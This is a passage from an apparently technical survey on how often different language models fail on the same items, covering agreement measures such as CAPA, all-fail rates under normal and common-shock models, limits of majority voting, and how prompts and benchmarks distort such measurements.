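Two Helm models that are both one standard deviation above average have a predicted agreement of 0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026, or 0.74. If both are one standard deviation below average, the predicted agreement is 0.52. This difference is much larger than the effect of sharing a company.

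Accuracy matters less on Hugging Face, where the corresponding predictions are 0.45 for two good models, 0.39 for two poor ones, and 0.38 for a good model paired with a poor one. The product term is positive whenever both models are on the same side of the average, so it partly measures whether the models are equally good rather than whether they are good. Models of similar size also agreed more.

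The published standard errors are 0.003 or less for every Hugging Face value in the table. They probably understate the uncertainty, because the regression's 60,726 pairs come from only 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs.

Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to the right one and therefore more attractive to accurate models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this from the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions. Its ranking of the models by ability, estimated from their wrong answers alone, had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking based on all their answers. Strong and weak models must therefore tend to choose different wrong options. For this reason alone, two strong models will agree more often than a strong and a weak one.

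### How CAPA works

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a single measure that covers both kinds of overlap. They objected that error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was, so they replaced it with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

Let q_A(o) be the probability that model A gives to option o. If both models drew their answers at random from their probabilities, they would both choose o with probability q_A(o) × q_B(o). Adding this up over the options of an item and averaging over all items gives the observed agreement:

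agree_obs = average over items of Σ q_A(o) × q_B(o)

For the chance level, let c_A be the average probability that A gives to the right option, and n the number of options:

agree_exp = c_A × c_B + (1 − c_A) × (1 − c_B) × average of 1/(n − 1)

The first part covers agreement on the right option and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. The last step is the same as for κ:

CAPA = (agree_obs − agree_exp) / (1 − agree_exp)

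Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two items that have two options each:

| | Right option | Model A's probabilities | Model B's probabilities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | first | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Item 2 | second | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.56 |

Both models favour the first option on both items, so both get item 1 right and item 2 wrong. Their right-or-wrong records are identical, so κ is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, or 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so the chance level is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21.

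With only two options, models that both get an item wrong must choose the same answer. Suppose there are four options and both models are certain of their answers. The chance level is then 0.5² + 0.5² / 3, or 0.33. CAPA is 1 if the models choose the same wrong option on item 2 and 0.25 if they choose different ones, while κ is 1 in both cases.

CAPA also depends on the models' confidence, so two models can become more similar on this measure just by becoming more confident. Comparing model A in the table with itself gives an observed agreement of only 0.75 and a CAPA of 0.49, because two random draws from the same probabilities often differ. Random variation between runs of a language model also lowers correlations computed from single runs.

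### The assumption of evenly spread wrong answers

The factor 1/(n − 1) in the chance level comes from assuming that a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues made this assumption because the order of options in a multiple-choice question is arbitrary, so "option B" has no popularity of its own, unlike a category such as "dog" in an image test. Leaving the factor out would amount to assuming that both models always favour the same wrong option, which would set the chance level too high.

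CAPA assumes that models spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, so it underestimates chance agreement when some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose two models each get half of the four-option questions right, independently of each other, and when they fail they choose the three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They choose the same wrong option on 54% of the questions they both get wrong, instead of a third, and CAPA is 0.08 instead of 0.

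This error shrinks as models improve, because shared failures become rarer. At 90% accuracy, the same wrong options would raise CAPA by only 0.01. If tempting options affected all models equally, they would make strong models look less similar than weak ones. They could help make strong models look more similar only if strong models were more likely than weak ones to choose the same tempting option. The results of Fei and colleagues make this plausible.

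### Whether similarity rises with capability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Because they compared only models from different developers, this trend does not merely reflect companies deriving one of their models from another.

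They also checked whether the result depended on the details:

- The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.
- It remained when they ignored the probabilities and used only each model's chosen option, so growing confidence can't be the whole explanation.
- It also appeared in ordinary error consistency and in a version of CAPA that compares all the models in a group at once.
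- Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend and varied widely.
- The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, than among the base models they started from.

Changing the architecture made less difference than one might expect. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the usual transformer design, with transformers of similar accuracy. Among base models, its CAPA was 0.06 with a transformer from the same developer and between 0.01 and 0.02 with models from Meta and Mistral. Among instruction-tuned models, it was 0.11 with the same developer's transformer and about 0.06 with the others. The highest values, 0.16 and 0.17, were between instruction-tuned transformers from different developers. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers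 may tune their models on similar instructions.

The most important alternative explanation is item difficulty. Suppose every model fails with probability 0.8 on a hard tenth of the questions. On the rest, weak models fail with probability 0.4 and strong ones with probability 0.02. On any given question, the models fail independently. Two weak models then have a κ of 0.06, because most of their failures are on ordinary questions, where they coincide only by chance. Two strong models have a κ of 0.62, because most of their failures are on the hard tenth. The strong pair's κ is about ten times higher, although the two pairs differ only in how often they fail on ordinary questions.

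Goel and colleagues sorted questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and found about the same average similarity at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder. Their result shows that hard questions don't produce much more similarity than easy ones. But the average includes models from all five accuracy groups, so it doesn't show whether strong models are still more alike than weak ones when both answer equally difficult questions.

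### The opposite result for generated programs

In Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiment, stronger models' programs had lower Z scores with other models' programs, meaning that their failed tests overlapped less. Stronger models also wrote code that was less like other models' code. These results seem to contradict both leaderboard studies.

Part of the conflict comes from which models the researchers paired. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. In the least correlated pair that Nogueira and colleagues found, 80% of GPT-OSS's programs were fully correct, compared with 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Kim and colleagues also found less agreement between a good model and a poor one than between two good ones.

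Two programs that fail very different numbers of tests can't have a high Z either. If one program fails one of ten tests and another fails seven, Z is at most 0.65, even when the single failure is among the seven. If both fail the same seven tests, Z is 3. A strong model may therefore have a low average Z only because its faulty programs fail fewer tests than those of the models it is paired with.

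The two kinds of study also compare failures at different levels. Leaderboard studies compare results on whole questions, so similarity rises if two models fail the same hard questions. Nogueira and colleagues calculated Z separately for each problem, using its tests, and then averaged over problems. If two strong models failed the same 20 problems and solved the other 204, their failures would overlap almost completely in a leaderboard comparison. Their Z could still be low if their programs failed different tests within each of those 20 problems.

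The studies also define shared failure differently. Kim and colleagues counted cases where models chose the same wrong option, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, even if the wrong outputs differed. This can't explain the whole conflict, because Goel and colleagues found the same rise using error consistency, which also ignores which wrong answer each model gave.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Nogueira and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest problems, which reduces the effect of difficulty. Leaderboards keep the hardest questions and some with wrong answer keys, and both kinds increase the measured overlap between good models' mistakes.

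The programming experiment had twelve models, so a few unusual ones could determine the pattern. The leaderboard samples are much larger, but they contain many related models, and all their models predate mid-2025. Neither result is therefore a reliable guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Both studies can be right, since strong models may fail on the same hard problems but make different mistakes in the code. Nogueira and colleagues have published their data, so someone could test this by treating each problem as one item and comparing only models of similar strength. The leaderboard result is the more relevant warning for an operator choosing a backup model, because she would normally pair two good models and needs to know whether they fail on the same tasks.

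### Forecasts that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared mistakes in forecasts. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions that had closed between 2019 and 2025 on the forecasting website Metaculus, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

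This conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation. Both errors subtract the same outcome, and that alone makes them similar. Write f_A and f_B for the forecasts and o for the outcome. The covariance of the errors is then

Cov(f_A − o, f_B − o) = Cov(f_A, f_B) − Cov(f_A, o) − Cov(f_B, o) + Var(o)

The last term, Var(o), does not depend on the models. Suppose one forecaster answers 30% to every question and another always answers 60%. Their forecasts never change, so the first three terms are zero and only this term remains. The correlation between their errors is 1, although neither used any information.

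Forecasters with useful but separate information have the same problem. Let d_A be the difference between A's average forecast for events that happened and for events that didn't. A perfect forecaster has a d of 1, and someone who guesses has a d of 0. If the two forecasts are independent once we know the outcome, the first three terms are Var(o) multiplied by d_A × d_B, −d_A and −d_B, and the sum simplifies to

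Cov(f_A − o, f_B − o) = Var(o) × (1 − d_A) × (1 − d_B)

This is positive unless one of the forecasters has a d of 1 or more. If both are equally good and well calibrated (events they rate at 30% happen 30% of the time), the corresponding correlation is 1 − d. This equals each forecaster's Brier score (the average squared error) divided by Var(o).

Spiro's three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Part of this error came from a constant tendency to overestimate, which doesn't affect a correlation. Without it, the average Brier score is about 0.162. Spiro doesn't report how many of the events happened. If half did, the variance of the outcomes, Var(o), is 0.25, and forecasters using independent information would have an error correlation of 0.65. If 30% did, Var(o) is 0.21 and the correlation would be 0.77, which is the correlation Spiro found.

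This comparison is rough because the models were not well calibrated. Overconfident forecasts add their own noise, which lowers the expected correlation. For example, if the forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.35, the first figure would fall from 0.65 to about 0.52. The models may therefore share some real errors, but much of the 0.77 correlation would remain even if they shared none.

Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which he takes from earlier research. That comparison means little unless the people answered equally difficult questions and the researchers calculated the errors in the same way. He also estimates that three models with this correlation are worth about 1.3 independent ones, although the usual formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), gives 1.2. The calculation shows how little averaging reduces the error, but it doesn't measure how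 much the models' mistakes overlap, because two ideal forecasters who always gave the true probability would have identical errors and would also count as one.

He was also concerned that the models had seen some of the outcomes in training, so he repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But this doesn't remove the effect of the outcome. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 you get by always answering 50%.

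A better test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a correlation. A positive correlation could still reflect public information that any competent forecaster would use. Comparing it with the correlation among human forecasters on the same questions would help show whether the models share anything more.

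Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation can't show this because calculating it subtracts each model's average error.

The résumé ratings of Kim and colleagues have the same weakness. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human rating, available for 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies. But human raters make mistakes too, and any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' errors. If the human ratings and the models' ratings all contained independent mistakes of the same size, the errors of any two models would still have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, though they treat the human rating as the right answer.

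*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough estimates of quantities, several times each, and compared their average errors on each question. The correlation between models averaged 0.83. Errors will be correlated if models guess too low for very large quantities and too high for very small ones, but removing this trend lowered the correlation only to 0.69. Repeated estimates by the same model were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model) after subtracting that model's average error on the question. Runs of one model were therefore independent given the question, and different models shared their average error on it. Models from the same family made no more similar errors than other models. Removing the 5.5% of questions whose listed answer was suspect changed the shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in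 the answer key were not the main cause.

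## When every model in a group fails

An operator who doesn't trust two models to cover for each other can add more. The relevant measure is then the all-fail rate β, the share of items on which every model in the group fails. For two models, β is the joint failure rate, which is 6% in the running example.

### A ceiling for votes and routers

Many ways of combining models, including majority votes, routers and cascades, end by picking one of the models' answers. A router predicts which model will do best on a question and asks only that one. A cascade asks a cheap model first and a more expensive one if the first seems unsure.

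On an item that every model fails, all the available answers are wrong, so it makes no difference which one the system picks. The accuracy of any such system is therefore at most 1 − β. Only a perfect selector, which finds a right answer whenever the group has produced one, would reach this limit. The most that a group can gain over its best member is

largest gain = failure rate of the best model − β

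In the running example, this limit is 10% − 6%, or 4 percentage points. It doesn't apply to a system that reads the models' answers and writes a new one, because the new answer can be right when all the others are wrong.

A low β leaves room for improvement that a real system may be unable to achieve. Chen tested 15 models on 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a perfect selector would have gained 4.4 points. Of the four routers Chen tried, the most successful captured 9% of that gain, with a confidence interval that included zero, and two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given a description of each model's strengths and chose Claude Opus 4.8 for every question. Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, it is hard to tell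 from a question's wording which one will be right.

### Why figures for pairs don't determine β

Most studies of shared failure report figures for pairs of models. With three or more models, these don't determine β. Suppose each of three models fails on 10% of items, and each pair fails together on 4%. Both columns of this table fit that description:

| Out of 1,000 items | Lowest possible β | Highest possible β |
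|---|---|---|
| All three models fail | 0 | 40 |
| Exactly two fail | 120 | 0 |
| Exactly one fails | 60 | 180 |
| None fails | 820 | 780 |

Every value in between is possible too. If all three models fail on a share β of items, each pair fails without the third model on 0.04 − β. Each model then fails alone on 0.02 + β, and no model fails on 0.82 − β. All these shares are nonnegative when β is between 0 and 0.04. β can't exceed 0.04 because each pair also fails whenever all three models fail.

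Every pairwise measure stays the same throughout this range. The conditional failure probability is 0.4, the ratio to chance is 4 and κ is 0.33, whether the three models never all fail on the same item or do so on 4% of items. No formula that uses only pairwise measures can therefore recover β, however many pairs it includes.

The example also shows that a low β doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, so two wrong models always outvote a right one. In the left column, the majority is wrong on 12% of items, more than any single model. In the right column, it is wrong on only 4%. A perfect selector would still do better with the left-hand group.

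β can't exceed the lowest joint failure rate of any pair in the group, and adding a model to the group can't raise β.

### Latent correlation and the normal model

Estimating β from pairs requires an assumption about how failures arise in larger groups. The usual assumption is that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each item and fails if the score is below a threshold. The share of scores below the threshold equals the model's failure rate, so for a failure rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the average score.

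If two models' scores are correlated, the scores tend to fall below their thresholds on the same items. The latent, or tetrachoric, correlation is the correlation between scores that would produce the observed joint failure rate. In the running example it is 0.83, while the ordinary correlation between the right-or-wrong records is 0.56. In the example with three models, the figures are 0.61 and 0.33. The ordinary correlation is lower because a right-or-wrong record shows only which side of the threshold a score fell on.

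For a group, the simplest version of this model gives every pair the same latent correlation ρ. Each model's score on an item is

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U has the same value for all models and represents how easy the item is, while ξ is a separate random draw for each model. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Once we know U, the models fail independently of one another, each with a probability θ that depends on U. All m models then fail with probability θ^m, and β is the average of this over items:

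β = E[θ^m]

For two models, the probability that both fail is E[θ²] in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of randomly chosen programmers, where θ is the probability of failure on a given item. The normal model adds a specific assumption about how θ varies from item to item.

### Items that defeat every model

The common-shock model makes a different assumption. On a share π of the items, every model fails. On the rest, each model fails with probability α, independently of the others. The all-fail rate is

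β = π + (1 − π) × α^m

To match failure rates of 10% and joint failure rates of 4%, π must be 3.6% and α must be 6.7%. We can now compare the two models' predictions for groups of different sizes in which every pair has these same rates:

| Models in the group | β if failures were independent | β in the normal model | β in the common-shock model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
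| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.44% | 3.6% |
| 67 | practically 0 | 0.04% | 3.6% |

The common-shock and normal models make the same prediction for two AI models because both fit the same pairs, but for 67 AI models their predictions differ by a factor of about 85. In a large group, β depends almost entirely on items with θ very close to 1. In the common-shock model, θ is exactly 1 for a fixed share of items. In the normal model, θ is always below 1, so each additional AI model has some chance of solving even the hardest item, and β falls towards zero as the group grows. Chen proves that the ratio between the two predictions grows without limit.

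Earlier work compared β with the independence column, using the ratio to chance that Bommasani and colleagues introduced. They found that systems trained on shared data reliably gave more uniform outcomes on standard fairness benchmarks, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups. Results for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. In 2023, Toups and colleagues studied the same question in commercially deployed systems.

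Their ratio works well for two or three models but is hard to interpret for large groups because the chance level is so small. For the ten models in the table, it would be about 44 million under the normal model and 360 million under the common-shock model. Either figure would show that failures aren't independent, but that was already expected. Comparing β with the normal model's prediction is more informative, since that prediction already accounts for the overlap between pairs.

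### All-fail rates among 67 models

Chen made this comparison with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small models. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the company Kaikaku, and its data are public. All 67 models answered 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and all of them failed on 17, so β was 5.2%. The one-factor normal model predicts a β of 2.1% from the average latent correlation, which was 0.78.

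| | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | Programming contests | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Items | 330 | 298 | 63 | 130 |
| Items that all models failed | 17 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| β | 5.2% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0% to 8.1% | 2.3% to 7.3% | 2.6% to 17.6% | up to 3% |
| Average latent correlation | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.51 | not reported |
| β divided by normal prediction | 2.5 | 8.3 | 3.1 | no value |
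| 90% interval for this ratio | 1.7 to 3.4 | 4.5 to 16 | 1.5 to 6.2 | no value |

The normal model predicted too few all-fail items on all three tests with open answers. The ratio of 8.3 on MATH-Hard is high because the latent correlation was lower than on MATH-500, which reduced the prediction. The models didn't fail together more often on MATH-Hard, since β was slightly lower there. With MATH-500's correlation of 0.78, the ratio on MATH-Hard would be 3.3. The science questions had no all-fail items, which Chen attributes mainly to the answer format.

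Giving every pair the same correlation is a crude simplification, so Chen also estimated a separate latent correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs on MATH-500. The prediction hardly changed, at 2.3%. These estimates weren't fully compatible with one another, and making them compatible lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which lowered the predicted β and may have exaggerated the remaining gap. A different formula, which allows more extreme failures to coincide, still predicted only 2.6%.

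The gap also grew with group size, as it would if a common shock made models fail together. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted β rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full group.

Mistakenly using the ordinary correlation as the latent correlation in the normal model makes the gap look much larger. On MATH-500, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.53. Using that value gives a predicted β of 0.16%, so the observed rate appears to be 32 times the prediction. Chen made this error in an earlier version of the analysis. On the programming problems, the same mistake would raise the ratio of observed to predicted rates from 3.1 to 17.

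Even the correct ratios are based on few events. Seventeen all-fail items are enough to show that the normal model's prediction was too low, but too few to show precisely by how much. It is also unclear why every model failed these items. The best model got only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems right, which seems low for the leading models of 2026. An automatic grader that can't recognise a right answer in an unusual form would fail every model on that item, and so would a wrong answer key. Chen had already replaced one grader because it marked long-winded models unfairly.

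The programming result is safer in this respect, because Chen used only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. But it includes only five problems that every model failed.

### The case for the normal model

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the normal model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They tested 12 models on 4,183 medical exam questions, turning each into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the right answer and the other a wrong one. They estimated the latent correlation for each of the 66 pairs of models, which averaged 0.55, and then used the normal model to simulate failures.

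The simulation was bound to reproduce how often pairs of models failed together, since the correlations were based on those rates. The test was whether it also reproduced the number of models that failed on the same item. The simulated distribution closely matched the observed one, and in both, nine or more models rarely failed together. Turkmen and colleagues concluded that the normal model describes shared failures among language models well.

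The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Turkmen and colleagues used 12 models, and the gap Chen found is small in small groups. They also compared the whole distribution, and most models got most items right, so their chart would hardly change if the statistical model underestimated the rarest outcome by half. Yes-or-no questions also make it less likely that every model fails, since a model that guesses at random is right half the time.

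Li and Hai provide stronger evidence that the normal model works in small groups, because they tested its predictions on new items. They asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items in four tasks:

- checking a claim against evidence
- checking worked mathematical solutions, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error
- reviewing short programs, of which 157 out of 357 contained a bug
- telling true answers from common misconceptions

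Each model judged every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, which gave 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai estimated the latent correlations separately for items that deserved approval and items that didn't. They used half of the items for the estimates and the other half to test predictions for committees of three to nine members, under every voting rule from requiring one approval to requiring unanimity. They scored each rule with a loss that combined the share of good items rejected with the share of bad items accepted, weighting wrong acceptances by how serious they were assumed to be.

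| Assumption about failures | Share of variation in losses predicted |
|---|---|
| Independent | 84.0% |
| One latent correlation for all pairs | 90.6% |
| Separate latent correlations for each pair | 96.7% |

Allowing for shared failures also improved the choice of voting rule, but only slightly. On a scale where rejecting everything scores 100, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.3. Setting the required number of approvals according to the costs, while still assuming that models fail independently, reduced the loss to 52.5. Also accounting for correlations between the models' failures reduced it to 50.8. More than four fifths of the improvement came from taking the costs into account, which an operator can do without measuring correlations.

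These results don't contradict Chen, since no committee had more than nine members. For the fit, Li and Hai had to adjust about 77% of the committees' correlation matrices, which were mathematically impossible as first estimated. They also left models that approve or reject almost everything out of their averages, because a latent correlation can't be estimated reliably for such models.

### Correlation within and between models

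Among the 20 open-weight models in Li and Hai's data, latent correlations between models from different families averaged about 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones. Between repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A vote among three runs of the same model therefore reduced the loss by only 0.1 on the 100-point scale.

The models had to reply with a single word, which leaves little room for variation between runs. When five of them could reason before giving a verdict on factual claims, the correlation between runs on bad items fell from 1.00 to 0.80. That was still much higher than the 0.38 that Li and Hai found between different models in a larger group that reasoned about the same task.

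Chen found a similar difference on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Failures had a correlation of 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. These are probably ordinary correlations, because Chen's ordinary correlation for a larger group on this benchmark was 0.38, which is close to 0.42. If so, they aren't directly comparable with Li and Hai's figures.

In Chen's test, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 depending on how Chen divided the data. The advantage disappeared when the models weren't equally good. In all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, the vote did worse than the best member by an average of 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on the easier questions.

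The evidence on model families is less consistent. Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Picking the most accurate models produced a group of mostly OpenAI models. The researchers instead added models one at a time, choosing whichever contributed the most new information about the right answer. With five models, this method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best model alone had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs, so even the better group improved on it only slightly.

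In Li and Hai's data, models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. The average correlation on bad items was 0.48 within families and 0.60 between them, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for ability and task. Turkmen and colleagues' largest family consisted of recent OpenAI models, while Li and Hai's included models that differed greatly in size, such as versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. A shared developer may matter less when one model is far weaker than the other.

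### How much voting can achieve

Under the normal model, a majority vote has a minimum error rate that no number of additional voters can remove. In a very large group, the share of models that fail on an item is almost exactly θ, so the majority is wrong whenever θ exceeds one half. This happens when the shared part of the score, √ρ × U, is below the threshold. For models with a failure rate p of less than one half, the limiting error rate is

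Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a threshold into the probability of falling below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Suppose each model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the latent correlation is 0.6. The threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.2), or −0.84. Dividing it by √0.6 gives −1.09, so the limiting error rate is Φ(−1.09), or about 14%.

A single model is wrong on 20% of items, and three models voting would be wrong on 17%. Adding those two models gives half of the improvement possible from voting. If the three models were independent, they would be wrong on 10.4%. In Li and Hai's data, latent correlations between model families were mostly between 0.24 and 0.85. Over this range, for models with 80% accuracy, the error rate that voting approaches as more models are added rises from about 4% to 18%.

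This limit is separate from β. In the normal model, β falls to zero as the group grows, so at least one model in a huge group would almost always be right. Voting would still give the wrong answer on 14% of items, because most of the models would be wrong on them. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, no rule for combining the answers can do better than this limit.

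Real committees also gained little from adding models. When Li and Hai expanded their committee from three models to 25, the loss fell from 24.5 to 19.4 on fact-checking and by 6 to 7 points on code review and misconceptions. On mathematics, the loss rose from 89.5 to 92.1, which was barely better than rejecting everything. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing on mathematics, so adding more of them didn't help.

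A common shock limits voting in much the same way. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates the effect for nine agents that answer a yes-or-no question. Normally each agent errs independently 20% of the time, and the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If the agents rely on the same misleading evidence in 10% of cases, and each is then wrong 80% of the time, the majority's overall error rate rises to 11.57%. A single agent's rises only from 20% to 26%, so testing single agents would give little warning of how much worse the vote has become.

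### When unanimous votes deserve checking

Agreement among agents normally suggests that they are right, but shared failures can make it much weaker evidence. In Krishnamaneni's example, a unanimous verdict from nine agents is wrong 10% of the time. This rises to 24% if the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, because all nine are then much more likely to be wrong together.

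This matters to an operator who can check only some of the verdicts. If a checker with a 2% error rate reviews about a quarter of them, starting with the closest votes leaves an overall error rate of 7.9% in the milder case, compared with 9.1% when the operator picks verdicts at random. In the more severe case, starting with the closest votes does worse than picking at random (10.0% compared with 9.4%), while starting with unanimous votes reduces the error rate to 6.7%.

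These figures come from invented error rates, and Krishnamaneni didn't test them on real agents. Li and Hai reach a related conclusion with the normal model. If the models' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, approval by eight of nine models can be better evidence that an item is good than approval by all nine. An operator can find out whether this applies by checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

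### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives an example of a majority vote missing answers that at least one model in the group got right. For 98.4% of its 305 multiple-choice questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% on its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the poor result to correlated errors. These clearly explain much of it, because independent models with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. But the group also included models that scored as low as 57.7%, and each one's vote counted as much as Gemini's. The majority vote still scored about ten points above the models' average of 74.6%, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model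 was best.

All 15 models failed on five questions, a β of 1.6%. The paper lists a likely cause for each. In two, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. One referred to an official resolution that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Some questions therefore do make every model fail, as the common-shock model assumes, but the failures may be due as much to the questions as to the models. An operator should still count some of these failures, since real users also leave out documents and ask ambiguous questions.

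### How many items a low β requires

With so few all-fail items, every estimate of β in these studies is imprecise. Showing that β is very low is harder still. Suppose all models in a group never fail together in a test of n items. If the true all-fail rate were β, this would happen with probability (1 − β)^n. The highest β for which this probability is at least 5% is approximately

3 / n

β is the rate at which every model in a group fails on the same item. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 items with no all-fail events. She needs about 47,000 items if one occurs, and about 63,000 if two occur. The calculation is the same for a pair of models as for a group of 67, because it depends only on the number of items and all-fail events.

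Even 30,000 items are unlikely to be enough if the true rate is close to the target. Two independent models that each fail on 1% of items have a joint failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. A 30,000-item test of these models would produce three joint failures on average, with only a 5% chance of producing none. A successful demonstration therefore requires either a true rate well below the target or a much larger test.

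With two models, she needs to run model B only on the items that model A fails, since only those can be joint failures. If A fails on 1% of the 30,000 items, that leaves about 300 for B. If B gets all of them right, the upper bound for P(B fails | A fails) is 3/300, or 1%, so the upper bound for the joint failure rate is again about 1 in 10,000. She still has to score all 30,000 of A's answers to find its failures.

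The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the test leaves out a type of input that every model fails on, and that type makes up 2 in 10,000 real requests, then β in real use is at least 2 in 10,000, no matter how many other items the test includes.

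## How prompts, answer formats and faulty benchmarks change the result

A model's failure record depends on the model and on the prompt wording, answer format, scoring method and answer key that the experimenter chose. When one of these choices causes two models to be marked wrong on the same items, they seem to share a weakness that neither has. If it affects only one model, the extra failures can hide a real overlap.

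### Wording as part of the input

The per-input failure probability θ_A(x) took the prompt for granted. Since a different wording w can change it, we should write θ_A(x, w). Suppose we give both models the same wording each time and average over many wordings. On a given item, the probability that both fail is

E_w[θ_A θ_B] = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov_w(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same wordings are bad for both models. It disappears if we draw a wording separately for each model.

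A single ambiguous template can make this term large. Imagine a template that lists four numbered options and asks for "the number of the right answer". One question is how many moons Mars has, and option 1 is 4, option 2 is 0, option 3 is 2 and option 4 is 1. A model that replies "2" knows the answer, but the scorer takes the reply to mean option 2 and marks it wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions have numbers as options and catch every model in this way, while two models otherwise fail independently on 10% of questions. The experimenter has four templates, of which only this one is ambiguous:

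| Template | Failure rate | Joint failure | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear one for both models | 10% | 1.0% | 0 |
| The ambiguous one for both models | 14.5% | 6.0% | 0.31 |
| Drawn at random, the same for both models | 11.1% | 2.2% | 0.10 |
| Drawn at random, separately for each model | 11.1% | 1.5% | 0.02 |

Which row matters depends on the use. An operator whose system sends one prompt to both models should measure dependence with that prompt, because any dependence it causes will also occur in her system. Someone comparing the models themselves should average over wordings, drawn separately for each model.

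An experimenter can also tune a prompt to each model, which removes failures caused by a poor prompt. This may raise or lower κ, depending on whether the models shared those failures. Tuning on the test items makes both failure rates too low.

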